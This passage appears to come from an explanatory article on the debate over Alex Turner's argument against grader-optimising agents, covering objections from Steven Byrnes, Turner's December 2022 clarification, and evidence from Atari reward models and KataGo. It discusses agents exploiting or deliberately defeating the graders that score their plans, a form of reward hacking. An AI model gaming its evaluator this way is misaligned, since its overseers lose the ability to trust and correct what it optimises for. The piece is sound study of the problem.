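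He also questioned whether an agent that values diamonds is free of the pressure that Turner describes. Suppose it runs a huge number of diamond factories and finds a process that uses less energy but leaves a few impurities. On that scale a saving of 0.001 per cent is enormous, so the agent has to decide how impure a diamond can be and still count as one. Its search for efficiency keeps producing borderline cases like this. The agent may try to decide them carefully, but nothing guarantees that it will decide them as people would.

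Steven Byrnes, another AI safety researcher, thought Turner was really arguing only against graders that are simple, never change, ignore how suspicious a plan looks, and face an extremely large range of plans. A grader could instead compare each plan with a billion stored patterns and combine the results, and would work about as well if a few patterns were wrong.

Byrnes also argued that removing the grader does not remove the conflict with the agent, and only seems to if we ignore the programmer. The programmer and the agent understand "diamond" differently, and where their understandings diverge, the programmer sees an exploit in what the agent considers an ingenious way to make diamonds.

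After talking to Byrnes, Turner attributed much of the apparent disagreement to unclear writing, and in December 2022 he added a clarification. Someone whose only aim in life is to find the plan he would rate as most fun is a grader optimiser, but someone who thinks of five ways to spend the day with his brother and picks the one that sounds most fun is not. This narrows the claim considerably. Turner's argument is still strong against building a grader optimiser, but it gives no method for making sure that an agent of the other kind values the right things.

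Turner had already considered graders that improve alongside the agent, and he doubted that they would keep up with an agent that understands how they work and tries to defeat them. The experimental evidence is mixed. Fresh comparisons prevented lasting problems with the reward models for Atari games, but retraining did not protect KataGo from new opponents.
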